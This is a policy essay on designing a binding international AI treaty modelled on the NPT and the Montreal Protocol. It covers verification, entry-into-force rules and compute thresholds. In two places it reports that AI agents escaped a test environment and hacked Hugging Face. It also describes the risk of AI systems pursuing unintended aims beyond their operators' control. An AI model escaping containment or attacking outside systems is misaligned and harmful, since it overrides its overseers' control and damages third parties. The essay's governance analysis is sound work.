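# Designing a binding AI treaty on the models of nuclear nonproliferation and the Montreal Protocol

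## The two treaties and what a binding AI agreement would have to do

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, aims mainly to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, agreed in 1987 and in force since 1989, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. People often cite both treaties as models for binding international rules on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). As of December 2026, no binding AI treaty with international verification appears to be in force, so the two treaties can only be compared with proposals for one.

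### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT divides its parties into two classes. A party is a state that has accepted a treaty's obligations, and a non-party is one that has not joined or has left. The treaty text, on the UN disarmament office's page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons or help other states make them. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, which are the declarations, records, inspections and measurements that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A declaration is a state's formal report of the items and sites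 that the treaty covers. The smallest missing amount that inspectors aim to detect is called the goal quantity. In exchange, Article IV protects every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament, without a deadline. The treaty has no organisation of its own. The IAEA carries out inspections, and the parties hold review conferences, normally every five years.

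Carl Robichaud, a nuclear security specialist writing in Asterisk magazine in 2023, notes that the treaty has 191 members and that only nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Robichaud does not give the treaty all the credit. He argues that in its early years it was more a signal than a barrier, and that proliferation was held back by American and Soviet security guarantees, export controls that suppliers tightened after India's 1974 test, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against acquiring the bomb.

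The NPT has had serious failures. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea built weapons after joining. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered only in the 1990s. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. According to the IAEA, 144 states had one in force by June 2025. Disarmament has gone less well than nonproliferation. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, and reports that the review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the latest deadlock to Iran.

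Iran is also the hardest current test of the inspection system. The IAEA has had no access to key Iranian nuclear sites since Israel and the United States struck the country in June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Before the strikes, the agency calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%; a bomb needs 90%. Such a stock shortens break-out time, the time a state needs after it stops complying to obtain what the treaty exists to prevent. In November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that selects the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study leaving the NPT, though La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that Iran remains a member for now.

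### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone regime began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which called for cooperation on monitoring, research and data exchange but required no reductions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). Under the Montreal Protocol, adopted two years later, developed countries accepted limits on some chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and on halons, which were used in firefighting. Developing countries received a grace period before the limits applied to them. Since 1990, a Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries' added costs of complying.

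The parties run the Protocol through regular meetings, with a secretariat under the UN Environment Programme. Each state reports annual data on controlled chemicals. An Implementation Committee of ten parties reviews suspected breaches and tries to bring the state back into compliance, often with technical or financial help. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) stresses the restrictions on trade in controlled goods between parties and non-parties, which gave reluctant states a reason to join. Independent expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The parties can then tighten an existing limit through an adjustment, which binds all of them without new ratification. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which states must ratify.

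All 198 parties to the Vienna Convention also belong to the Protocol. Few treaties have produced physical results like the Protocol's. Countries have eliminated nearly 99% of controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026), and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around mid-century.

The Montreal Protocol has still had breaches and gaps. In 2018 scientists used atmospheric measurements to show that emissions of CFC-11, banned since 2010, were rising, which national reports had not shown. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced the emissions to illegal production in China. A similar gap persists between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas. It is one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), many of which replaced ozone-depleting chemicals and turned out to warm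 the climate strongly. The parties agreed to reduce HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which 176 of them had ratified by late 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

Funding has also become harder to agree on. The Protocol's technical panel estimated in 2026 that the Fund would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. The parties agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years. Australia and the United States argued that the previous three-year budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, so the shortfall may be less serious than it looks.

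### Where the models part ways

The NPT's classes of states are permanent. A state that tests a bomb today cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, because the qualifying date passed in 1967. The Montreal Protocol sets the same kind of limit for every country but gives developing countries some extra years to reach it. Only a few countries can now train the most advanced AI systems. A treaty modeled on the NPT could make their lead permanent, which would give other countries reason to refuse it.

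The treaties also use different means of control. Nuclear safeguards track physical material that inspectors can count and measure. The ozone regime relies mostly on national reports, trade rules and payments. It had a relatively easy target, since only 15 companies manufactured the chemicals, by one count that the Stimson Center cites. Those companies could also develop and profit from substitutes, which weakened their opposition. It is much less clear what an AI developer could sell in place of a more capable model.

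The NPT is also very hard to amend. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board. That is tolerable for a fixed ban on acquiring bombs. A limit on AI would probably need frequent revision as hardware and training methods improve, so the Protocol's adjustments look more useful for that purpose.

### Chips, training and the harms in question

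Most proposals focus on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model with a program that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Researchers measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations).

The work requires AI chips, processors built for training or running large models. The usual yardstick is the Nvidia H100, which can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Suppose a training run needs 10^26 FLOP (an illustrative figure, not a proposed limit) and the chips achieve 40% of their top speed. One H100 would need almost 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 of them, and the chips alone would draw some 20 megawatts of electricity, before cooling. Since the chips must exchange results constantly, developers usually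 place them close together in data centres with fast connections.

This concentration makes a treaty on chips conceivable. Robichaud, in Asterisk, identifies computing power as AI's likely choke point, as enriched uranium and plutonium are for nuclear weapons, because outsiders can locate and observe large server clusters. He adds that it is hard to tell whether the owners are using them for good or ill. How closely chips resemble nuclear material is disputed, not least because a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy.

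Advocates of a treaty worry about three kinds of harm. An AI system might pursue aims its operators did not intend and be impossible for them to stop, someone might misuse AI for purposes such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and states or companies might cut back on safety because they fear falling behind in a race. These harms call for different rules. Keeping models away from criminals would not prevent a law-abiding developer from losing control of a system in its own laboratory. Robichaud notes that AI safety experts worry about civilian systems as much as military ones. Inspections that could only certify that a data centre served peaceful purposes would therefore miss much of the problem.

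### The fear of complying alone

A government may believe that limits would make everyone safer and still refuse to adopt them alone. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed international oversight of atomic energy, but the plan failed. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, was certain in retrospect that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, knowing that Truman would not give up the American one.

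An example with invented numbers shows what a treaty has to change. Two rival states each value mutual restraint at 3, a mutual race at 1, and restraint while the other side races at 0. Let *p* be one state's estimate of the chance that its rival will comply. Restraint then has an expected value of 3*p* to that state. If racing while the rival holds back is worth 2, racing has an expected value of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), and restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Good verification might then be enough, because it gives each side reason to believe the other will comply.

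If racing alone is worth 4, racing is worth 3*p* + 1, which exceeds the 3*p* from complying however trustworthy the rival is. Inspection alone therefore cannot sustain the agreement. The parties would also have to add a penalty for cheating or a reward for compliance worth more than 1 point. Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about which of these cases is closer to the truth, and nobody knows how large or lasting an advantage the winner of an AI race would have.

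### What "binding" means

A treaty binds states under international law once they have consented to it, usually by ratification. If one of them breaks its obligations, the others have legal grounds to respond. A political declaration records shared intentions without creating legal obligations. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on AI risks, but none of them took on a legal duty to limit anything. Domestic law can bind companies directly and be enforced through courts and fines, but it applies only within a state's own jurisdiction, and the legislature that passed it can repeal it. A treaty normally depends on domestic law to reach companies, so each state promises the others that it will pass and enforce the necessary rules. Those common rules are a minimum, and any party may do more.

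Alternatives to a treaty have advantages, chiefly speed. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new international bodies, notes that informal norms can influence behaviour without being legally enforceable. National measures can also have effects abroad, as export controls on chips do. The review warns that states increasingly prefer to adapt existing institutions and that American policy has shifted towards nonbinding agreements. But these alternatives do little for a government that fears complying alone, because its rivals can change course without breaking a legally binding commitment.

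A treaty can also be legally binding without requiring much. The Vienna Convention was binding but required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The NPT's disarmament article is as binding as its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, but it sets no date or quantity that anyone could check. An AI treaty would need both legal force and obligations precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a state had met them.

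### The idea of an "IAEA for AI"

The comparison with nuclear controls is older than the current generation of AI products. *International AI Institutions* covers a 2013 proposal by Wilson for a treaty on emerging technologies and a relatively early plan by Nindler for an enforcement agency, modelled partly on the IAEA, that the Security Council could back with force in extreme cases. The comparison drew wider attention in May 2023, when Sam Altman and other leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". By superintelligence they meant AI far more capable than humans. They had in mind an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

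Others proposed different versions of the idea. Chesterman proposed an agency whose main red line would cover autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and AI that people might be unable to contain. PauseAI, a campaign group, wanted an international body to approve training runs above a certain size. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, called for a treaty that drew on the NPT and the IAEA. Ho and colleagues more cautiously proposed an organisation that would set standards and might monitor compliance through self-reporting or inspections of large data centres.

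The Montreal Protocol had no such slogan, and its influence is harder to trace. Several AI proposals contain parts similar to the Protocol's. Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify each country's AI regulation, with trade barriers against countries that fail. Whitfield suggested a framework convention followed by a protocol, which resembles the sequence from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, although his example was the UN climate convention. The table matches the main parts of the two treaties to the closest AI measures.

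| Task | NPT | Montreal Protocol | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to limit | Nuclear weapons, with controls on nuclear material | Production and consumption of listed chemicals | AI chips and large training runs |
| Check compliance | Declarations and IAEA inspections | National reports, with atmospheric measurements as a cross-check | Declarations of chips, inspections of data centres |
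| Reward members | Access to peaceful nuclear technology | Grace periods and the Multilateral Fund | Shared access to AI or computing power |
| Control trade | Safeguards as a condition of nuclear exports | Restrictions on trade with non-parties | Conditions on trade in chips and AI products |
| Revise the limits | Amendments that need many consents | Adjustments that bind all parties | Thresholds that parties can revise quickly |

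The best-known objection to an "IAEA for AI" concerns knowledge more than law. Robichaud argues that the IAEA works because experts understand how a civilian reactor should operate and which nuclear activities could lead to a bomb. When he wrote in 2023, there was no comparable consensus on which AI activities were unsafe or whether anyone should monitor them. He still thinks weak rules are worth having because they can be strengthened after a shock. Strengthening the nuclear regime took about three decades and was prompted by India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. An AI treaty that began with equally weak rules would probably have to be strengthened much faster.

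## Choosing the legal form and the first parties

Governments that want binding limits on AI have to choose a legal form and decide who negotiates first before they agree on specific numbers. The legal form could be one complete treaty, or a general framework convention with a binding protocol added later. The United States and China could strike a deal that others join, or all interested states could negotiate together from the beginning.

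### How the Vienna Convention led to the Montreal Protocol

In a framework convention, states agree on general aims, set up regular meetings, and leave most of the specific duties to later, separate treaties called protocols. Each state decides whether to ratify each protocol.

The ozone negotiators started with a convention that contained no controls because they could not agree on which controls to include. In the early 1980s the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to follow them in restricting CFCs in aerosol cans. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its manufacturers little because they had capacity to spare. At Vienna in March 1985, delegates adopted the convention and asked the UN Environment Programme to restart talks on a protocol, with 1987 as the target. Two months later British scientists reported the ozone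 hole over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirty months after the convention.

The convention gave negotiators some useful procedures, including rules for adopting protocols and settling disputes. But it did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments adopted the Protocol, so the legal framework cannot explain much of the speed. The new science and the target date probably mattered more. The UN climate convention used the same two-step design but produced results far more slowly. States adopted it in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol, with binding emission targets for industrialised countries, in 1997. Kyoto took effect only in 2005.

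### One treaty or two steps

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take the single-treaty approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction risk from AI. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can proceed safely, while letting people keep using current, safe applications.

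Before committing to a complete treaty, a government can see what its rivals must do and how inspectors will check them. It can also trade concessions, as non-nuclear states did when they agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. But a dispute over any one part can hold up the rest.

A complete treaty can be more flexible than the NPT. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* suggests that policymakers study civil aviation, whose rulebook has lasted from propeller planes to jets that land themselves. The Chicago Convention of 1944 put the basic obligations in the treaty and the technical standards in annexes. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, can revise an annex by a two-thirds vote, and the revision takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that cannot follow a standard may notify the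 others and depart from it. This opt-out is acceptable for many aviation rules, but it would defeat the purpose of a cap on training compute.

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, makes the most detailed case for a framework convention on AI. They think it may be the most tractable option, because states can agree to a wide scope now and fill in the details later. They also warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective, so they propose a hybrid that keeps the wide scope but sets specific obligations and means of implementation from the start on issues where states already agree.

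Incident reporting and pre-release testing seem the most plausible candidates for those early obligations, since more than 20 leaders called for both in September 2026. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, a framework convention could begin with commitments that outsiders can check. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and recommended a conditional treaty under which strict oversight begins once a model's training compute passes a threshold.

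Villalobos and Maas also complain that proposals for AI institutions often rest on light analogies with existing ones and skip the detailed questions of treaty design. The analogy with the Vienna-to-Montreal sequence is a good example. That sequence moved quickly after a discovery alarmed the public, and the industry involved had few producers and promising substitutes. AI has had alarming events too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other developers then reported similar incidents. These events have led to much diplomacy but no binding limits so far.

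The strongest argument against adopting a framework convention first and a protocol later is the delay. The Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention by thirty months, which was fast for environmental law, but developers can release several generations of frontier models in that time. If governments do choose a framework, they could reduce the delay by drafting the first protocol alongside the convention and setting a date for its adoption, as the Vienna delegates did.

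### Who should negotiate first

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. They left the article on safeguards blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Other governments then pressed for stronger language on peaceful nuclear energy and disarmament. They got some of it before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, although the non-nuclear states never obtained a deadline for disarmament. So a treaty that starts with two powers can still change when others join the talks.

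A small core of first parties can agree quickly, but it may do so by leaving out the hardest problem. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the early 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington asked for seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed with Britain that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

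The case for a US-China core in an AI treaty is that the two countries lead the field and each fears the other as a rival. A deal between them would address that fear directly, and two governments can agree on a text more easily than 190. War on the Rocks describes a possible deal in which each side declares large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, without either having to accept a cap. This makes sense if both want to avoid surprises and neither expects a small lead to last. If a lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the country in front has little reason to take part, as in the earlier example where racing alone was worth 4.

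The same article treats a two-country deal as a simplification, because a real regime would also depend on other states that host AI chips, cloud services and parts of distributed training runs. Without their cooperation, a developer barred from a large training run at home could rent capacity abroad. These states may resent rules they had no part in writing, especially if the rules preserve the American and Chinese lead.

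An open negotiation would give every country a voice and make the result easier to defend in countries with no frontier developers. But if delegates work by consensus, any determined government could slow the talks. A large majority also can't make up for the absence of the states that matter most. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It has been in force since 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

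Some writers want to start without either superpower. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a coalition of countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. These countries would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies met common safety requirements, including independent audits. LaForge and Orr want the coalition to prepare an agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The plan could influence what companies sell without needing Washington's consent, but it is weaker for models that a company trains and uses internally and does not sell.

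The right starting group also depends on what the treaty is meant to do. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* compares a nonproliferation regime, a verification regime, and an international monopoly on advanced AI. Countries that have the technology could start a nonproliferation regime by agreeing not to spread the technology. A verification regime would require the main rivals to open their facilities to inspectors, and a monopoly would require them to hand over their most advanced work to a joint body. The paper suggests that monitoring could be less invasive under a monopoly, but that countries might lose some sovereignty. It concludes that it is too soon to tell which of the three is most feasible.

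### Entry into force

A treaty binds no one until it enters into force, and its drafters set the conditions for that. These conditions can ease a state's fear of complying alone. In the earlier example, a state received 0 if it held back while its rival raced, and 1 if both raced. If the treaty takes effect only after both have ratified, the first to ratify can keep racing and still receive 1 while it waits, so it loses nothing by ratifying early. Either state could still cheat once the treaty is in force.

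Under Article IX, the NPT could not enter into force until the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union had ratified it, along with 40 other signatories. Those three governments were the treaty's depositaries, which keep the official copies. The treaty entered into force in March 1970, about 20 months after it opened for signature. It did not require ratification by France or China, and neither joined until 1992.

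Under Article 16, the Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 states or regional organisations that together represented at least two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the controlled substances. The minimum of 11 prevented a few large consumers from starting the regime on their own, and the two-thirds share ensured that it would cover most of that consumption. The Vienna Convention also had to be in force, which required 20 ratifications. The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed.

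An AI treaty could apply the same idea to AI chips, counted in H100 equivalents. If ratifying states must hold at least a share *T* of the world's stock, any state or group with more than 1 − *T* can block the treaty by staying out. No official count of chips by country exists, so suppose that the United States has 70% of them, China 15% and all other states 15%.

| Share that ratifying states must hold | Share needed to block | United States alone | China alone | All other states together |
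|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | More than 33.3% | Can block | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| 80% | More than 20% | Can block | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| 90% | More than 10% | Can block | Can block | Can block |

With these numbers, copying Montreal's two-thirds rule would be a mistake, because the United States and ten countries with hardly any chips could bring the treaty into force without binding China. China could block the treaty alone only if the required share was above 85%. At 90%, however, the remaining countries could also block it if enough of them acted together. Drafters who consider the United States and China essential would do better to require ratification by both by name, as the NPT's drafters did with its three depositaries, and add a minimum number of other ratifications.

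The result would also depend on whether chips are counted by ownership or by location. Suppose that 10 of the American 70 points are in data centres that American companies own abroad. Counting by location would give the United States 60%, China 15% and everyone else 25%. Under an 80% rule, the other states could then block the treaty together, which they could not do if chips were counted by ownership. A condition based on chip production would raise a different problem, because most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, which is not a UN member and which most governments do not recognise as a state.

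Montreal's drafters based each country's share of consumption on a past year, so no government could gain a veto by consuming more. The same approach would discourage states from buying chips just to increase their bargaining power, but the baseline would quickly go out of date. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, the baseline would omit three-quarters of the chips in existence two years later.

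Strict conditions for entry into force also carry risks. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifying parties, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States, with about 36%, refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, some months after the EU had agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 states on a named list, and it has still not entered into force.

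Naming only the United States and China would avoid most of this, but either could still hold up the treaty indefinitely. Developers might also rush to finish large training runs between signature and entry into force. States can agree to apply some of a treaty's provisions provisionally during that period, and a temporary freeze on the largest runs would be an obvious candidate.

### What governments have accepted so far

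A framework convention on AI already exists, but it addresses different problems. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, and the United States signed on the first day. The convention covers public authorities and private bodies acting for them, and gives each party some choice in how it addresses risks from other companies. It does not apply to national defence, and parties may exempt activities that protect national security. It largely excludes research on systems not yet available for use, so a frontier model still in training would mostly fall outside its scope. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members. This condition is easy to meet and does not require ratification by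 the countries where frontier developers are based.

A broader group of governments has asked for more but has not committed to it. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a statement on frontier AI. The text on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. Press counts vary, partly because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

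Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is generous at this stage. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, specifies no thresholds and creates no agency. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were absent from the original list. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the statement by the end of October.

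Governments do not agree on the legal form either. At the UN General Assembly in September, Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention and the United Kingdom a set of global principles, according to Regroup Playbook. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also said he wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. In July 2025, China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the American security think tank NIPP sees as an attempt to build a rival to Western institutions. Red Lines, a campaign for international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, had asked governments for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but they had not reached one by early December.

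The United States and China have taken only narrower steps. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that senior officials met on 20 September and pledged more talks on AI safety. President Trump and President Xi met later that week, and the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it does not limit the AI that either country builds.

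The two leaders were together again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the meeting that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, but he also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi urged the two countries to address AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that it was "past time" for international frameworks. Trump seems to object mainly to global bodies, and he has been willing to deal with Xi directly. A bilateral arrangement therefore looks more likely than a UN treaty while he is in office, though even that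 would probably begin with exchanging warnings and information.

In the United States, a treaty also needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all vote. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988 by 83 votes to none. The Democrats will have 56 seats after the November 2026 elections, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, so a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. Wiblin finds AI less partisan in Congress than one might expect. But the Senate cannot approve a treaty that the president refuses to sign or submit.

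Robert Trager earlier proposed that an international body certify each country's AI regulation, but for now he sees little hope of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI development. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay of December 2026, published in Greek as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), he recommends a new international organisation to set AI standards, modelled partly on the boards that govern global finance. The standards those boards set usually have no legal force until governments write them into domestic law. A similar body for AI could start without a treaty and prepare technical rules that a later treaty might make binding.

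## Deciding what to limit and where to set the thresholds

A treaty has to limit something governments can measure. The NPT and the Montreal Protocol both rely on measurable proxies for the harm they aim to prevent. Nuclear inspectors track plutonium and uranium, and ozone officials add up tonnes of listed chemicals. An AI treaty needs a similar proxy for danger and a numerical threshold for it.

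### What the two treaties measure

The Montreal Protocol limits each country's production and consumption of listed chemicals. Article 1 defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from factory and customs records without following each chemical to its final use. Each chemical has a weight that reflects how much ozone it destroys. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 count as 140 weighted tonnes. The limit applies to the weighted total for a group of chemicals, so a country can choose which ones to cut first.

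This total is only a rough guide to the damage. CFCs in an old refrigerator may escape decades after a country counted them as consumed. The formula also leaves out chemicals that factories use up in making other products, although some of these leak.

The NPT bans the weapon itself, but IAEA inspectors spend most of their effort on material, because obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium is usually the hardest part of building a bomb. The amount inspectors aim to detect, called a significant quantity, is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Below that level, the significant quantity rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further to use it in a bomb.

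The IAEA says it cannot exclude the possibility that a state with these amounts could make a nuclear explosive. The amounts include an allowance for losses in processing, so they differ from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% contain some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

The IAEA pairs each quantity with a time limit for detection. It has traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a state could turn either into bomb parts within days or weeks. It allows three months for spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

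Critics have long considered the quantities too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and in the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled state could build a bomb with far less. The IAEA kept its figures. Lower figures would require more inspections, and in some plants they would be smaller than the measurement error. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its margin of error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

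### What an AI treaty could limit

Most proposals for frontier AI start with training compute. A compute limit covers large models whatever their purpose, including those a company never sells. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends compute as an indirect but practical measure of risk, because developers need a great deal of it to train a frontier model and regulators can act on it before a dangerous model exists. The paper proposes a "pause button" for AI training, and one of its eight authors is from PauseAI.

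A developer has the exact figure in its records. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, FLOP.

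A compute limit would not cover a small model trained on, say, data about viruses, and it might not cover one trained with little compute on the answers of a larger model. It also doesn't account for what happens after training, when a developer can often get better results by letting a model work longer on each problem. And a fixed limit becomes less effective as training methods improve.

Chips are easier for outsiders to count. Manufacturers know how many they sell, customs officers can record shipments, and inspectors can visit the buildings. A limit on chips would restrict both training and the number of copies of a finished model that a country could run. But a count shows only what the owner could do with the chips, since the same cluster can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions.

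A cluster's theoretical speed can also be misleading. Al Ramiah and colleagues explain that slow memory or slow links between chips can prevent a large run from using all of that speed. They consider these details too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger, and would keep them for closer checks.

Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to measure the harm it could cause. Tests might check whether it can help someone design a pathogen or break into a computer network, and they could catch a small but dangerous model that a compute limit missed. Developers and government institutes with access to the model can run these tests, but persuading a rival state to open its best models would be much harder. Tests also cannot cover every way a model might fail, which is why Al Ramiah and colleagues reject them as the main trigger. And a model has to exist before anyone can test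 it.

The remaining option is to limit deployment, meaning the release or sale of a model. Regulators can see a public product without inspecting a laboratory, and a rule at this stage could reduce misuse by customers. It would do little about systems a developer uses internally. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in War on the Rocks, recounts how OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. A rule that applied only on public release would not have covered them. A government could also use a model in secret for years without releasing it.

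The most workable treaty would probably combine a legal limit on training compute, a count of chips to check compliance, and capability tests to show when the limit needs to change. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using tests this way. For example, if a new model matched the previous best with a tenth of the compute, regulators could lower the threshold. They admit that nobody has settled which tests to use, and they want a large safety margin until testing becomes more precise.

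### Compute thresholds in current law

Governments already use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The main thresholds in EU and US state law are as follows.

| Law | Training compute | Main consequences | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Regulators presume "systemic risk"; the provider must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents | These duties have applied since August 2025 |
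| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Developers must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents; those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Large developers have similar safety and reporting duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

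Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold and below the American ones. Under the European rules, a provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that does. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. California's threshold includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a developer cannot stay below it by dividing the work into stages.

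A company that crosses any of these thresholds must produce documents and follow procedures, but it can continue training. It therefore has only a modest incentive to hide a large run, and regulators can rely heavily on what companies tell them. A treaty that banned runs above a certain size would create a much stronger incentive to cheat.

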